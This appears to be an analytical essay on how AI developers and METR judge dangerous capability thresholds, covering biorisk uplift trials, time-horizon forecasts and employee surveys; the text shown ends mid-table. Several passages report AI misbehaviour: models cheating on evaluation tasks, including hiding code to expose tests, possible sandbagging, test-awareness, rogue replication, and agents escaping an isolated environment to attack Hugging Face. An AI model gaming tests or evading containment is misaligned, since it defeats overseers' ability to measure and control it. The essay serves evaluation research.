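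The policy put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that it must apply the higher level if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. An inconclusive test therefore leads to more safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it could return to the lower level if further tests cleared the model.

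Deloitte's specialists also found substantially higher risk in parts of the weapons pathway, and some outside testers reported that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. However, Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 weapons-related questions, below both the limit of 27 and its predecessor's score of 18. Anthropic distrusted that test because people had graded it by hand.

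Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. On two automated virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule the danger out, a score above 80% would establish it, and anything in between called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, and Anthropic noted that both scores were below the upper limit. Under a presumption of danger, the lower limit is the one that matters, and Sonnet 4 had exceeded it. Anthropic cleared the model on the evidence as a whole, including an uplift trial that used an earlier and probably weaker version.

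If refusing to certify Opus 4 was a false failure, its consequences were small. Anthropic still released the model on schedule, with some additional computing cost and some legitimate questions blocked by mistake. A certifier whose only alternative is to cancel a release faces a much harder choice.

### What critics made of the planning trial

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, objected that Anthropic did not explain where its limits came from or how Deloitte scored the plans. With a control score of 25%, reaching the limit for significant added risk, an uplift of 5, would have required a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift is 4, so no result could have reached that limit. The lower limit, an uplift of 2.8, could be reached with a score of 70%.

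They also noted that a written plan leaves out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory, which sceptics regard as the real obstacles. Anthropic had conceded that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for the real thing, but it kept a similar limit to be conservative.

The defense of keeping the rubric secret is that publishing it might help someone plan an attack. Ho and Berg partly accept this, but the range of possible scores is hardly dangerous information. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3, because existing tests don't strongly show that AI lets amateurs build weapons but don't rule it out either. The burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe, so a vague test is a better reason to criticize a company for claiming safety than for declining to claim it.

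Few developers had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a non-profit's comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic, though OpenAI had run one earlier with GPT-4.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

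Three of the five tasks were core tasks that together stand in for the steps of building a virus. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of those three.

| Group | Completed the core tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI | 4 of 77 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 5 of 76 | 6.6% |

The test for uplift gave a *p*-value of 0.759, far from significant. According to the abstract, mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This fairly describes the trial's result but is too strong as a claim about the models.

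### "No significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The null hypothesis was that AI doesn't help, so the trial started from a presumption of safety. Five people in the control group finished, so at least 13 of the 77 AI users (17%) would have had to finish for the test to reject that hypothesis. If ten had finished, twice as many as in the control group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

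An interval is more informative than the *p*-value. The observed difference is 5.2% − 6.6%, or −1.4 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points

The 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is rough when so few people succeed. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9. The data are compatible with AI doubling the completion rate or with AI making novices do much worse. Hong and colleagues report the same comparison as a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

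How many people would it take to detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%? For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number per group is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 250

The trial had about 76 people in each group. Hong and colleagues planned for that number because they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than forecast, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

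Because the main outcome had few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the fact. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper end matches the earlier one by coincidence), and that the probability of at least some uplift is about 85%. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

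This is suggestive, but weaker than a planned result, because researchers who choose a model after seeing the data have more freedom to find an effect. It also applies only to single tasks, and someone 1.42 times as likely to complete each of three independent tasks would be 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The pooled estimate for the core tasks is only 1.32, so the gains don't seem to have compounded, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35.

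### The same trial with the burden reversed

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a safety claim should rest on a test of whether the effect lies within limits fixed in advance, not on a non-significant result. Only the upper limit matters to a certifier, so the right design is the non-inferiority test that drug regulators use, with the margin set at the smallest uplift that counts as dangerous.

For the laboratory trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference is 5.4 points. On the ratio, by the method Hong and colleagues used for their interval, it is 2.2. The verdict then depends on the margin:

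| Uplift that counts as dangerous | Upper bound from the trial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 5.4 points | Refuse |
| 6.6 points or more | 5.4 points | Certify |
| 10 points or more | 5.4 points | Certify |
| Twofold or more | 2.2-fold | Refuse |
| 2.8-fold or more | 2.2-fold | Certify |
| Fivefold or more | 2.2-fold | Certify |

The second and fourth rows differ, even though a rise of 6.6 points would double the control group's rate, because that rate is uncertain. If the true rate without AI is only 4%, a rise of 4 points is already a doubling. A certifier has to decide before the trial whether the harm depends on the number of extra people who succeed or on the ratio between the success rates with and without AI.

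So the trial is good evidence against a very large uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that matters for safety and ask for 95% power to detect it, which this trial exceeded. Detecting a doubling with 95% power would take about 440 people per group. If the models make no difference, a trial would still need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that uplift is below 3.3 percentage points, half the control group's rate.

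Even where the table reads "certify", the verdict assumes that the trial could have revealed uplift, and there are reasons to doubt that. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker would have more time and might use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A third group with an expert human tutor would have served as a positive control. If about 6% of tutored novices had also finished, the tasks would have been too hard to complete in eight weeks, whatever help people had.

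But other features of the trial probably made success easier in both groups. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks. Nobody knows how this affected the difference between the groups.

### How old the evidence is

The trial's last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. The newest Anthropic model in the trial was Opus 4.1. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared, and Mythos 5.2 by November 2026. Anyone who cites the trial in support of a current model is relying on results from people who used models more than a year older.

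The trial's age matters because the margin for growth is small. With a limit of 2.8 and an upper bound of 2.2, uplift can rise by about a quarter before the old trial stops supporting certification. In Anthropic's planning trials, uplift rose by two thirds, from 1.53 with Sonnet 3.7 to 2.53 with Opus 4. The two trials measured different things, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that one new model could use up the margin.

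An eight-week laboratory trial usually can't be finished by a model's release date, so certifiers tend to choose between old evidence from a realistic trial and recent evidence from a less realistic test, such as a two-day writing exercise. As a compromise, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on cheap benchmarks, and keeping human trials for spot checks. The regression would need data from many past trials, and so far there are few. It would also have to extrapolate, because new models tend to score higher than the models in those trials. Ho and Berg propose running laboratory trials at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, which would at least limit the age of the evidence.

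### Tests that can rule danger out but can't prove it

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, argued in 2024 that most tests for dangerous capabilities are informative in only one direction. A model that does badly on a test of biological knowledge would probably not help an attacker much, because an attacker needs that knowledge and a good deal more. But a model that does well may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its Opus 4 evaluations between "rule-out" tests, which are the majority, and "rule-in" tests, which usually require human trials.

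Failing an easy test can be strong evidence that a model is safe, even when passing it is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones pass. Failing then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by eight, because only 5% of dangerous models fail, compared with 40% of safe ones. Passing multiplies those odds by only about 1.6.

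The argument holds only if nearly every dangerous model would pass the easy test. This condition fails if elicitation is poor, the model deliberately underperforms, or the test requires something an attacker could do without. For example, a model may be bad at multiple-choice questions about virology and still be good at encouraging a discouraged novice to keep trying.

The method also stops working as models improve, because safe models start to pass the easy test too, and a test that every model passes can't show which ones are safe. Opus 4 and its predecessor both beat the expert average on one virology test, and Anthropic then regarded that test as saturated. Righetti worried that developers would respond with one slightly harder test after another, until models passed them all and decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. He wanted people to agree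 in advance on a test hard enough to settle the question, and described a large randomized trial in which novices try to make a harmless virus.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest anyone has come in public, and it supports half of the argument. Its models had outperformed experts on written benchmarks but produced no detectable rise in completed work, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Failure on an easy test is reassuring because the real task is harder, but failure on a test that 19 in 20 people fail, with or without AI, is much less reassuring, because an attacker with a year to spend might succeed. Righetti also left open what success rate should cause alarm, and asked whether 5% would be enough. About 6% of each group succeeded in this trial, and there is still no agreed answer.

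### Anthropic's biological thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its leading models are below the threshold for helping novices. Its policy, rewritten in 2026, now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic summarised them in September 2026, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

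In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 helped novices. In July 2026 it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and in September it went further and judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. It released the smaller Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Opus 5. No published trial has shown that any of these models lets a novice finish the laboratory work, and the policy does not require a trial to show this.

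The contested finding is now that models fall short of CB-2. Anthropic has said this of each model, with declining confidence. The June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, "with some uncertainty".

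The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The newer wording appears harder to meet, because a model that greatly helps a capable team without replacing its best member could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

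Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not trigger CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the evidence from its system card. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research scenario with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said this would have been impossible without it, and in another, 14 of 16 did. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made pervasive errors of judgment. These estimates of what people could have done without AI are opinions, not measurements from a control group.

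The blogger agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. Anthropic had at least published a limit of 2.8 before the 2025 planning trial. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a related difficulty, that the CB-2 finding depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

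For now, the safeguards differ by customer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the two versions' outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, which makes a low score on a capability test harder to trust.

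## METR's upper bounds on OpenAI's models

The biology trials measured how much a model helps a person. METR, a non-profit, tests what models can do with little human help. It looks mainly for the ability to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and for *rogue replication*, in which a model obtains money and computers, keeps the computers running and evades attempts to shut it down. Either could cause harm before the developer releases the model, so testing only the finished model may be too late. METR therefore tries to put an upper bound on how capable a model the developer could build over the next several months.

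METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, gives the full argument. METR concluded that this model, and any that OpenAI built in the following six months, posed a low risk of either capability if progress continued at its past pace.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR ran the model on tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, mostly in software engineering, and fitted a curve to its success rates. In the form that METR (2026) uses in a technical note, the chance of success on a task is

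1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The interval comes from a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which randomly draws families of similar tasks from the test suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the correlation between similar tasks.

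### Projecting to April 2026

METR applied the same resampling to OpenAI's earlier models, which gave a range of plausible growth rates. It combined each growth rate with a horizon for the new model and projected forward from 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. METR's upper bound for each future date was the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

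This bound is five times the measured horizon. Including the 60 days, the projection covers about seven months of growth. A model starting at 2 hours 42 minutes would reach the bound by doubling its horizon about every three months, and one starting at the top of the interval by doubling about every six months. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months over the long run and every four months more recently, so the bound was cautious compared with past growth.

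METR then adopted a looser bound of 20 hours, because it believed that most other ways of doing the extrapolation would also stay below that. Only some of the steps are statistical:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the curve and resample | 75 to 350 minutes | Statistics, given the tasks and human times |
| Project past growth rates | A range of future horizons | Statistics, if the trend holds |
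| Start 60 days early | Adds roughly 20% to 40% | Judgement |
| Take the 97.5th percentile | 13 hours 25 minutes | A chosen standard of proof |
| Loosen the bound | 20 hours | Judgement and confidential information |
| Compare with the two dangers | Low risk | Judgement |

The 97.5% figure leaves out the chance of a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, so it is not the probability that OpenAI's models would stay below the bound. METR said it could not rule out such a break in the trend.

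### How dangerous is a 20-hour horizon?

METR claimed only that the time horizon at which a model would become dangerous is somewhere above 20 hours, so nobody can calculate the safety margin.

A model with a horizon below 20 hours can still complete many 20-hour tasks. METR expected the length of task that models complete 80% of the time to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to β = 1 in the formula. A model with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes would then complete 40% of tasks that take a person 20 hours. One of METR's examples of such a task is writing a text adventure game from a specification. METR tried that task and another of similar length five times each, using two versions of the model, and every attempt failed. With five failures in five attempts, the upper bound on the success rate for each task is 45%.

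METR called this level safe because a tenfold speed-up would need almost full automation. If researchers spend more than a tenth of the original working time checking and correcting what the model wrote, they cannot work ten times as fast. For rogue replication, METR argued that a model would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably while the police and fraud teams were looking for it. METR also treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on real performance, because models that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

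Later data support that last step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure is 33 times shorter than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI estimates the time its own staff would need. Success also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

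### What OpenAI told METR

The argument also relies on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true without verifying them. METR introduced an "assurance checklist" to collect such statements for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence in the results. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also stated that it knew of no evidence against METR's core results, and that it had shared any tool or elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically.

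METR could not have replaced these answers with its own tests. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that doubled the horizon, the bound for April 2026 would have been about 27 hours instead of 13, and METR's data would not have shown it. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. METR found it reassuring, but readers can't check it.

METR checked for sandbagging by reading or scanning 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. Only 31 of these transcripts came from the capability tests, and the rest came from scenarios about misbehaviour. In an earlier positive control, METR's automated monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. At that detection rate, 31 clean transcripts are compatible with sandbagging in up to 12% of runs, at 95% confidence. METR called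 its evidence on sandbagging weak.

METR also had little time. OpenAI gave it an early version of the model on 4 November and warned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the results so far. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

### How the forecast turned out

The bound held for OpenAI's models, as far as METR measured them. In June 2026, two months after the forecast date, METR estimated 11.3 hours for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard scoring, below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

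*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's forecast didn't cover Anthropic, so these results don't refute it. But a government that read the report as covering the whole industry would have been wrong within six months.

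Experienced forecasters were surprised too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the best model at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

An upper bound requires tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly every task, the suite is *saturated*. There are then too few failures to locate the point where success drops to 50%, so very long time horizons fit the data almost as well as short ones. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end still shows that the model is capable, but the upper end is too high to certify it as below a danger threshold.

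In its November 2025 report, METR had estimated how close the suite was to saturation by constructing a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as any model had. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that looked faulty. The forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore near the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR would have needed longer tasks to test it properly.

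METR added longer tasks in January. METR (2026) reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. By May the enlarged suite was also running short of sufficiently long tasks, and METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

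### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by cheating, for example by finding the hidden answers. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. This lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes and the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six.

METR also tried the least favourable treatment, which counted the cheating as success and removed the seven faulty tasks. This gave a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR did not use this result in its forecast. If it had scaled the forecast up in proportion, the bound for April 2026 would have been about 26 hours, above the 20 hours it had called safe. The treatment is deliberately harsh, since METR looked for faulty tasks only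 among the model's failures. Even so, the forecast stayed below 20 hours partly because of how METR scored a few runs.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring made far more difference. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The table applies a 20-hour line to METR's three estimates, although METR itself did not set one for this model:

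| Cheating runs | Horizon | 95% interval | Verdict if presumed dangerous | Verdict if presumed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Refuse | Certify |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Refuse | Certify |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Refuse | Unclear |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. The 11,400 hours are more than five years of full-time work, and no task in the suite is close to that long, so the figure means only that the data did not establish a useful upper limit.

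Counting a run as a failure because the model cheated can understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding such runs removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives credit for programming the model didn't do, although finding a way around a test is itself a skill that rogue replication would need. A certifier who presumes danger can't rely only on counting cheating as failure, because that assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better. Rewording the tasks may also help, since METR believes prompts and instructions affect how often models cheat.

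### Who bore the burden of proof

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

In November 2025 METR took on the burden of proof itself. The upper end of the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was under six hours, so the model would have passed a strict upper-bound rule with a 20-hour threshold. In June 2026 the test was inconclusive but the verdict was still favourable, which in effect moved the burden to anyone who thought the model was dangerous. The model tested in June would have failed a strict rule under every scoring method.

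The trend is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had used its tests to check that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on the trend, but it had no reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the trend to infer what that model could do. METR would have reached the same verdict about a model that broke the trend, unless the other benchmarks had shown the difference.

If evaluators pass each model because it is only slightly better than the best existing ones, many small steps can also add up to a large one that nobody has assessed. Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before. In its November report, METR conceded a related problem, that defining "incremental development" by the resulting capabilities is circular, and promised to use calendar time or computing power instead.

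METR's verdict was probably correct, since four months later OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If so, a strict rule would have wrongly failed the model, as it will any safe model on a saturated suite. Testing on longer tasks would have been a reasonable response to that failure.

METR was also reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and other misconduct, because this suggested that the company would catch worse behaviour too. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the following month, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for several days. This is some evidence against relying on the developer's monitoring when a capability test fails.

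### Criticism of the task suite

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. He objects that the tasks are artificial, and that METR drew most of them from a larger set in which about a third have public solutions that models may have memorised. Many of the people METR timed were recruited through its employees' professional network, and METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work. It had about three successful human attempts per task. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired.

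Most of these flaws make models look more capable than they are. That is a serious problem for the people Witkin was arguing against, who use the chart to predict rapid automation. It is much less serious for a certifier, because a bound that is too high can make a safe model fail but won't make a dangerous one pass.

Other errors could lead to false passes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for failed human attempts, which raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, so it understates how long hard tasks take. An increase of that size would have raised the forecast for April 2026 to between 17 and 20 hours. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

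Witkin also complained that METR's intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%, and that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, this bias would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and models would be improving faster than the chart shows.

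A forecast also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth rates that include the easier range would overstate later progress, which again errs on the safe side.

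### Independence and METR's work since September

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies. The large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, and it depends on them mostly for access. For both evaluations of OpenAI's models, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published text. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and reports that it changed no conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR says the public should therefore not treat that evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

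METR had better terms when it spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide what access METR gets, which falls far short of the independence expected of bank examiners.

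METR's findings at Anthropic also bear on its forecasting method. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. METR's forecast for OpenAI, published in November 2025, assumed that past growth would continue. METR has not published the same analysis for OpenAI, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether growth accelerated there too.

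In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. One of them, from Anthropic, finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, so a 60-day allowance for internal models would have been too short there.

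The same findings qualify METR's argument about automation. People still directed the research at Anthropic, and its models sped up the work without having to finish long projects alone. METR had treated a tenfold acceleration as dangerous, but Anthropic set its own threshold at twofold.

On 20 November METR published a new measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks far longer than those in the old one, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

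METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An upper bound depends on failures like these, but they are hard to collect because people have to grade each answer and may disagree about what counts as useful.

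## Company decisions when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Outside testers such as METR can only advise. The developer decides whether its own model is below a danger threshold, and it pays for the extra safeguards or the delay if it is not. Anthropic set a rule in advance for inconclusive evidence, followed it for a while, and then replaced it. OpenAI has also had to decide what to do when the evidence about hacking was inconclusive.

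### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which led to the stricter protections for Opus 4, required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently below" each threshold. If they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would then add the next level of safeguards and check that the model hadn't reached the next higher threshold.

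To make the case, staff had to work out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and find strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to test versions without safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide an ability, and allow for the prompting, tools and further training that an attacker could realistically use. They had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision and had to show the board their reasoning before releasing the model.

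The policy never quantified how strong the evidence had to be. The first version, from 2023, did call for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this margin. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support a specific number. After that, the policy strictly assigned the burden of proving safety but was vague about how much proof was enough.

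A model needed the full assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, or six months of improvements in elicitation. If a model fell short of both limits, the company did not have to make a case that it was below the danger threshold.

If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would also pause the training of equally capable models. Anthropic expected to rarely need any of these measures.

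### Opus 4.5 and a survey of 18 employees

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had a set of tests for ruling this out, reasoning that a model that fails small research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed most of these tests. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the capability out, and the model scored 0.604. In another test, its best attempt sped up a piece of low-level code 252-fold, against a limit of 100-fold. It fell short on writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 69% of the harder checks against a limit of 90%. Anthropic conceded that one of its main suites was at or near saturation and no longer useful for ruling anything out.

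Anthropic therefore asked 18 technical employees, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, to judge the model after each had spent more than two hours trying it on their own research. The company decided beforehand to count the capability as ruled out if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had reached the threshold, and their median estimate was that it doubled their productivity. Two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats.

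The result was much stronger than the rule required, because the model would still have passed if eight of the 18 participants had answered yes. A company in which eight of 18 experts believe a model can do the job has hardly ruled it out. Even the fact that none of them answered yes is limited evidence. If the participants were a random sample, it would put the share of staff who believe the model can do the job below about 15%, at 95% confidence. But this only limits how common the opinion is, and colleagues who work with the same tools can all be wrong in the same way.

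Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". For a model above the threshold, the policy required stronger security, which was already in place, and a written argument that the model wouldn't cause harm by pursuing aims of its own. Anthropic made the verdict matter less by promising to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

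### Opus 4.6 and the follow-up questions

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. It saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic planned to discontinue them. In the code-speeding test, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and a 190-fold speedup with the standard one. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup takes a human expert about 40 hours. The experimental scaffold more than doubled the score, so a certifier who relied on the standard one would have needed a large safety margin.

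Anthropic again relied mainly on a survey, this time of 16 employees who were not chosen for heavy use. It asked whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. The answers were less uniform than before:

| Answer | Employees |
|---|---|
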